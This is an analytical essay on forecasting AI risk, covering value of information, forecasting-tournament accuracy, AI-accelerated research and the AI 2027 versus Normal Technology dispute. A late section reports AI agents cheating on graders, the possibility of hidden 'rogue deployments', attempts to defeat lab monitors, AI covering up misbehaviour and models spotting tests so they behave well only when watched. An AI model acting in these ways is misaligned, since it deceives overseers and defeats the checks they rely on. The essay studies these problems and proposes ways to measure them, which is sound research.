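The disagreement is the same size in every row, but the break-even risk, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, falls between the two estimates in only some rows. Research is worth most when the government has equally strong reasons to act and not to act. If the precaution removed only half the risk, the break-even risk would be twice as high.

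One sceptic in the 2023 study made a similar point, saying that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy, since both were "too damn high". Two people who think this way could narrow the gap between their forecasts without changing what either would do.

The two standards can give very different results for the same question. The crux that A and B disagreed about was expected to cut their gap by 4.5 points. But if delay does as much harm as 5 points of risk, A favours delay at 20% and would still favour it at 35% or 10%, so the answer is worth nothing to A. B would switch to favouring delay only after a yes, which would raise B's risk estimate to 5.5%. A yes has a 10% chance, and delaying would then save 0.5 points, so the answer is worth 0.05 points to B. The METR question would be worth nothing to either Blake or Yael, because Yael's forecast stays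 far above 5% and Blake's stays far below it.

A question whose answer would widen the disagreement can be worth more. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, and they would no longer support a delay whose harm equals 5 percentage points of risk. At a 5% chance of a solution, the answer is worth 0.05 × (5 − 2), or 0.15, to that person, three times what B would gain. It is worth nothing to the median sceptic, who opposes the delay either way.

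Two sides can also agree on what to do after an event without agreeing on how likely it is. One question in the 2023 study asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times as bad. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value of information. But if both disasters happened, the sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3%, while the median concerned participant's would be 17%. Both estimates would then be above the break-even point for a precaution that costs 1. The sceptic would reject the precaution today, but both could support a law that brings it into force if the disasters occur.

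## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100, but the outcomes of some shorter-range questions that similar groups answered are now known. An analyst can use these to test how often outcomes fell within the range of the panel's forecasts, whether opinion shifted toward the more accurate side, and whether the groups moved closer together. A panel can pass one test and fail another, since forecasters who agree may share an error.

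### How often outcomes should fall inside the spread

If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all outcomes fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles, so a single outcome outside that range means little. If only 4 of 20 unrelated outcomes fell inside that range, something would be wrong with the forecasts, because a well-calibrated panel would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

The range in LEAP's charts is the wrong one for this test. It shows the spread of experts' central forecasts, which Murphy and colleagues warn is not a confidence interval because it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty made up about half of the total variance in LEAP's first waves, so the standard deviation of the pooled distribution was about √2, or 1.41, times that of the central forecasts. If the distributions are normal, the middle half of the central forecasts extends 0.67 ÷ 1.41,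 or 0.48, pooled standard deviations either side of the mean. For a well-calibrated panel, that range should contain the outcome only about 37% of the time, so a reader who expected 50% would wrongly call the panel overconfident.

A yes-or-no question has no such range, so the analyst looks at the probability each forecaster gave to what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

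Four of the forecast questions were about AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
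|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave the four results probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models led to all four results. If they amount to only one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios. The right figure is probably much closer to 2.8 than to 65.

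The experts did not do better overall. Experts in climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

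Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. A median does not remove errors that participants share, such as underestimating AI.

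### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute also tested whether participants with better scores held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government therefore can't use these scores to decide whether the sceptics or the concerned are right about AI catastrophe.

The test could have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

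A forecaster with a good record on AI may be less reliable about catastrophe. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. The technical predictions were mostly right, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones were wrong. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on both kinds of event.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and hardly affect the dispute.

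### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

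AI solved two of the problems in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

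LEAP's question has not formally resolved, however, because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute reporting a solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends an unhurried evaluation. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no, even though AI solved two problems in 2026. Seven years passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. A similar delay would make the answer for 2030 no as well.

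If people claim a solution they found with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely without AI. This requirement could matter for the Riemann proof, since MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes proof should raise less doubt, since an AI system produced it.

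### What the proofs show about each forecaster

Suppose the Clay Mathematics Institute eventually accepts one of the proofs, so that the answer for 2040 is yes. A forecaster who gave 81% did better than one who gave 30%, having assigned 2.7 times the probability to what happened. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now give the first a 73% chance. That is a modest change, and the result doesn't refute the second forecaster, since events with a 30% chance happen often.

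The early date is more surprising. Spreading the median expert's 20.4% for 2030 evenly over the five and a half years from July 2025 gives about a 5% chance of a solution by the time OpenAI published, 14 months later. If the expert allowed two years for the Clay rule, the 20.4% applies to proofs published by the end of 2028, and the chance rises to about 7%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 40% for 2030, which implies 10% or 16% on the same assumptions. The date therefore favours Mayland's forecast over the median expert's by about two to one.

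Forecasters may also have given the same number for different reasons. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, and thought the rules might explain other panelists' low figures for 2030. If one forecaster gave 20% because they had doubts about AI, and another because they doubted that the Clay Mathematics Institute would act in time, the proofs count against only the first. An analyst would need the forecasters' written reasons to tell the two cases apart.

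Part of the disagreement was reducible when LEAP asked the question. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and this statement influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Mayland noted that other panelists may not have seen it. Reading it would not have settled the matter, because they would still have had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Even OpenAI's researchers were unsure what their own system could do. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes one of them, Noam Brown, on setting it to work on all six open problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

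Two biases make this question look more favourable than it should to people who expect fast progress. It could resolve yes at any time but could resolve no only after 2040, so early results from questions like this can only favour them. The question also attracts attention because the event happened. Even if a panel correctly gives a 5% probability to each of 20 unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one occurs.

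The proofs provide less evidence about catastrophe than about mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky considers the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign people most often named in advance, and expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. A sceptic could reply that a computer can check a proof, but much of the work in LEAP's definition of AGI has no such check. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform humans in most fields by 2100. Someone who thinks the proofs were equally likely with or without a coming catastrophe has no reason to change their risk estimate.

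### Changes in expectations for 2040

LEAP panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 in the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, in April and May 2026. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and also tracked the public's answers.

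| Mean expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs the most, moving towards the experts, who had expected a larger impact. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. This fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters had been less accurate than experts about AI, although the two panels are different.

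Experts also came to agree more on which level was most likely. The share who put the highest probability on level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. The averages changed only a little, partly because larger individual changes offset each other. About a quarter of the experts and superforecasters moved by more than a full level, 15% up and 11% down.

Much uncertainty remains. In wave 8, experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which represents an event comparable to the rise of humans. With the mean of 8.06, these figures imply a pooled standard deviation of at least roughly 1.1 levels, over five times the change in the experts' mean. The distribution shifted upward and the two specialist groups converged, but neither change shows that the total spread narrowed.

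Both waves came before the two proofs, so the responses can't show how panelists reacted to the proofs. Progress was already overtaking some forecasts while wave 8 was open. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

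### Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions

The forecasts of AI's impact may have converged because superforecasters learned from a year of AI progress, or because they deferred to the experts, whose first forecasts the institute published in November 2025. Events can't show which explanation is right, because the institute considers the question about AI's impact inherently subjective and will never resolve it.

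Either group could have eliminated the disagreement over the Olympiad by adopting the other's forecast in 2022, but the effect on accuracy would have depended on which group deferred. The squared error was 0.914², or 0.84, for the experts' 8.6% and 0.977², or 0.95, for the superforecasters' 2.3%. The average error would have risen from 0.90 to 0.95 if the experts had deferred, and fallen to 0.84 if the superforecasters had.

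Good evidence can move people's forecasts further apart before it brings them together. Suppose AI progress will be rapid, and one forecaster gives this a 20% chance while another gives it 1%. Independent results then arrive, each five times as likely if progress will be rapid as if it won't. Both forecasters agree on that ratio, so they multiply their odds by five after each result.

| Results seen | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in points |
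|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 56% | 5% | 51 |
| 2 | 86% | 20% | 66 |
| 3 | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| 4 | 99% | 86% | 13 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97% | 3 |

Every result moves both forecasters closer to the truth, but the gap between their probabilities more than triples before it shrinks, even though the gap in log odds stays at 3.2. If they are advising a government that has to decide after the second result, their probabilities will be further apart than they were before the first, although each forecaster now gives better advice.

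## Questions that research could settle

A new result can push two forecasters further apart even when both learn from it, so a funder has to choose questions carefully. Research can settle a disputed question in time if someone can obtain a relevant observation before the decision, such as a 2028 vote on an AI safety law, and if both sides have said in advance how that observation would change their forecasts. If they haven't, each side can accept the result and explain it in its own way.

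METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that nearly meets all these conditions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that evaluations had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

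A negative result would not make the experts and superforecasters agree. If the experts gave the positive result a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave it 20%, a negative result would have to move them to about 19.7% and 5.5%, a gap of 14 points, for their forecasts to be consistent.

The pilot also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in one year. The median expert gave each a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap did not close even when forecasters supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Evidence about the speed of AI research could therefore settle much of the dispute about speed but almost none of the dispute about harm.

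### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best-known dispute about the pace of AI is between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Both appeared in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. They argue that people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, and that AI can gain some kinds of knowledge only through slow real-world experience. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

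AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals had been slow to install official prediction tools. It also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so slow learning may be a weakness of current AI that later systems will not share. In this account, the most important users are the AI labs, which can adopt their own models immediately and use them to build better ones.

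In July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published that November, lists eleven points of agreement. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will move the bottleneck to another, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

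The two camps disagree about what comes later. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds its own successors. The article names no equally clear early observation that would count against *AI 2027*, though both camps call for metrics that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

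People disagree about whether such metrics can exist. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the two views make much the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there will be plenty of evidence before then but perhaps nothing conclusive, and he worried that people would therefore not change their minds.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

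Even some people who worry about AI had modest expectations for 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

The most direct way to measure the effect is to let some people use AI and not others. In early 2025, METR did this with experienced open-source programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) reported a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for the ten programmers from the first study, but the interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the time by 4% for the 47 new programmers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

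METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI would save 27.5% of the total time, but if the programmer held back those three tasks, the study would measure a saving of only 5%. A study four times as large would halve the width of the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

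Staff surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but people are poor judges of how much faster they work. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic has also tried measuring what AI does instead of how much time it saves. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was, from no AI to full autonomy.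 Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The overall speedup in research can't be calculated from the 26% alone. If that work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halved the time for the other 74%, research would be 2.7 times as fast. Claude also rated its own work, and outside evaluators could check its ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

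The Forecasting Research Institute approached the question through benchmarks in LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, so the result shows that the forecast was too low but gives little indication of how far off it was.

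The strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 with models from all developers included.

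METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, which is well above Greenblatt's range. But if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, METR's lower figure, AI alone would have made it 1.24 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that in August Anthropic publicly said the speedup was less than twofold, while its private report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

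The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. To cross it, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly be the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

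A lab could settle most of the dispute about how much AI currently speeds up AI research within months. It could draw projects from its own research queue before anyone chooses among them, then randomly assign whole teams to use either the newest model or one from a year earlier. Few researchers would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. The lab should measure improvement in training efficiency rather than lines of code. Evaluators could confirm the result without publishing how the improvements work.

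Even a precise answer would not settle whether faster research produces AI that speeds up research further. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

### How far algorithmic progress depends on computing power

If AI makes researchers ten times as fast but they still have to queue for the same chips, progress may speed up only a little. People who expect an intelligence explosion think better ideas can largely make up for limited computing power, while sceptics think experiments will become the bottleneck.

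Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress show the size of this disagreement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5 times and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic had estimated roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40 times.

Suppose progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to a power α, with computing power held fixed. If a fivefold speedup doubles progress, then 5^α = 2, so α is log 2 ÷ log 5, or 0.43. The same calculation converts the other estimates.

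| Estimate | α | Labour speedup needed for 1.8 times the progress | Progress if labour speeds up 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 0.43 | 3.9 | 7.3 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 0.33 | 5.8 | 4.6 times |
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 23 | 2.4 times |

METR's central estimates imply that progress at Anthropic was about 1.8 times as fast with AI as without it. With Anthropic's exponent, its researchers would have to be working 23 times as fast to produce that gain, which is hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain in the title of Redwood Research's post. A good measurement of their speed would therefore help answer this question too. But a constant exponent is a simplification. If chips set a hard limit, α would fall as labour sped up, and all the figures in the last column would be too high.

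New data on pretraining answer the question less directly than they first seem to. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models in the record, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

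The acceleration could come from better algorithms, more computing power or both. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used spare computing power. This explanation does not involve AI speeding up research. It would produce a burst of progress that later fades, whereas automated research should produce faster progress that lasts. Seeing whether progress stays fast over several more models would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations.

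In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad indices of ability did not. METR tentatively attributes this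 to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

A lab could separate the effect of training compute from that of algorithms by training models with its 2024 and 2026 methods, using both 2024 and 2026 amounts of compute for each. Suppose the old method's loss is 1.00 with the smaller amount and 0.95 with the larger, and the new method's is 0.93 and 0.85. Of the total fall of 0.15, extra compute alone accounts for 0.05 and the better method alone for 0.07. The remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction between the two, like the interaction between climate models and scenarios.

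A different experiment would show how much finding better methods depends on computing power. A lab could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar research teams and compare their discoveries a few months later. If progress rises with computing power to the power 0.3, doubling a team's budget increases its progress by 23%. If the exponent is 0.7, the increase is 62%. Before the trial, both camps could write down the exponent they expect. The result would describe only teams and budgets of today's size, and would not show whether ideas that work in small experiments keep working in the largest training runs.

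### Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real jobs

Both camps accept that a high benchmark score overstates how well AI would do a job. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so even a superhuman score on software problems would not mean AI could replace software engineers. *AI 2027* holds that the gap between scores and job performance is smaller, and that some research benchmarks are important evidence of how close labs are to automating their own work.

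A gap between benchmark scores and finished jobs can arise because errors compound over many steps. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed and AI completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A four-point gain on a benchmark could therefore more than double the number of finished jobs, while the same gain from 50% to 54% would leave that number close to zero.

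METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at tasks closer to real research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the results. Models kept improving exponentially at tasks a computer can check, such as coding. But METR staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

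AI judgment may be catching up in some kinds of research. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Gains may also be largest where labs concentrate their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that setup. If so, a score may predict performance well in jobs that resemble the training tasks and poorly in other jobs.

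Revenue is a more realistic measure of usefulness, but it can support either side. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Part of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic grows about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

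In a discussion at Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*. The newsletter's author replied that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinary for such a young technology, but very low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores implied. Both sides could take encouragement from the same figure because neither had said beforehand what revenue would follow from a given score.

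A better test would use work that clients have already paid for. Researchers could give 500 such assignments from many occupations to people and to models released over two years, and ask clients to accept or reject the results without knowing who produced them. A sample of that size would measure an acceptance rate near 50% to within about 4.4 percentage points. Before seeing the results, each camp would predict the models' acceptance rates from their benchmark scores.

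The trial could finish well before 2028 and would show whether better scores lead to better work. It would not show how fast employers will reorganise around AI, which depends on law, liability and management, or whether AI could hold a job for years rather than complete one assignment at a time.

### Whether training produces unwanted goals

Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which is not always what developers intended. A model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, and some researchers fear it may also acquire lasting goals of its own. The two camps agree that current training has not solved these problems and that evaluations often miss them. But Narayanan and Kapoor think controls outside the model can contain much of the danger, while *AI 2027* expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

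There is good evidence that gaming happens. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which found many cases of cheating but judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR later examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

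These findings do not show whether the problem grows with capability. Later models get longer tasks and more freedom, so they have more chances to misbehave, and developers also change how they train them. Incident counts also depend on the monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 21,000 actions by AI agents in August 2026, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A stricter monitor would have blocked more, even if the agents had behaved the same way. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* lists three-week attempts to defeat the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which revealed new weaknesses. It also lists a warning that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

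Another flaw in tests designed to catch bad behaviour is that models can notice them. In November, METR published work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor comparing 19 alignment evaluations with 36 capability evaluations. Recent models increasingly told the two apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Suppose models behave perfectly whenever they notice a test. An older model that misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and notices 20% of tests would misbehave in 8% of tests. A newer model that misbehaves 15% of the time but notices 70% of tests would misbehave in only 4.5%, so it would look safer although it is more dangerous.

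To find the trend, researchers could train a series of models from weak to strong with the same method and the same flawed grader. They would plant loopholes whose use they can detect, then measure how often each model exploits them in tasks copied from ordinary use. They would vary the amount of reinforcement learning in separate runs to distinguish the effect of capability from that of training. They would also have to measure how often each model recognises a test, and correct for it.

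Neither camp has published how a rising or falling rate would change its forecast, so the question does not yet meet the last condition. A short survey before the experiment could collect those answers. After the experiment, people could still disagree about whether gaming a grader leads to seeking power, and about systems far more capable than any in the series.

### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

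AI that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or help defenders fix them first. In the joint article, both camps agree that wider use of AI may help defenders respond to cyberattacks and other threats, but the article doesn't estimate whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

AI that helps attackers and defenders equally can still favor one side. Suppose a system has ten flaws, defenders search first and repair everything they find, and an attacker then searches independently with the same AI. If the AI finds each flaw half the time, there is a 25% chance that the defenders miss a given flaw and the attacker finds it, so the attacker finds at least one and gets in 94% of the time. If the AI finds each flaw 90% of the time, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99% only about 10%. Better AI helps the defenders in this example, but only because they make repairs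 before the attacker searches. If they are too slow to repair anything, the attacker almost always gets in.

Biology may differ from cybersecurity because defence takes longer. A company can release a software fix in a day, whereas a vaccine needs testing, production and distribution. AI that sped up design equally for attackers and defenders could therefore leave defenders behind for months.

Many tests measure only how much AI helps an attacker. A trial should instead give AI at random to attackers, defenders, both or neither. With invented numbers for cybersecurity, the share of successful attacks might be:

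| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 8% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 25% |

A test of attackers alone would show an increase of 30 points, but the increase is only 5 if both sides have AI. Teams could run such trials on isolated copies of real networks within months. In biology, they could use harmless practice tasks to compare how much AI helps people with laboratory work and how much it shortens detection, diagnosis and the search for treatments.

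According to participants' answers in the 2023 study, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise if superforecasters came to think that technology able to cause extinction was very likely by 2100, while the concerned group's would not change. Results on biology could therefore matter to sceptics without closing much of the gap between the groups. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a trial tests particular models, and attackers can choose the least protected targets instead of the ones in the experiment.

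### The joint article's predictions in late 2026

A year after the joint article, some of its shared predictions already have an answer.

| Shared prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may outperform experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
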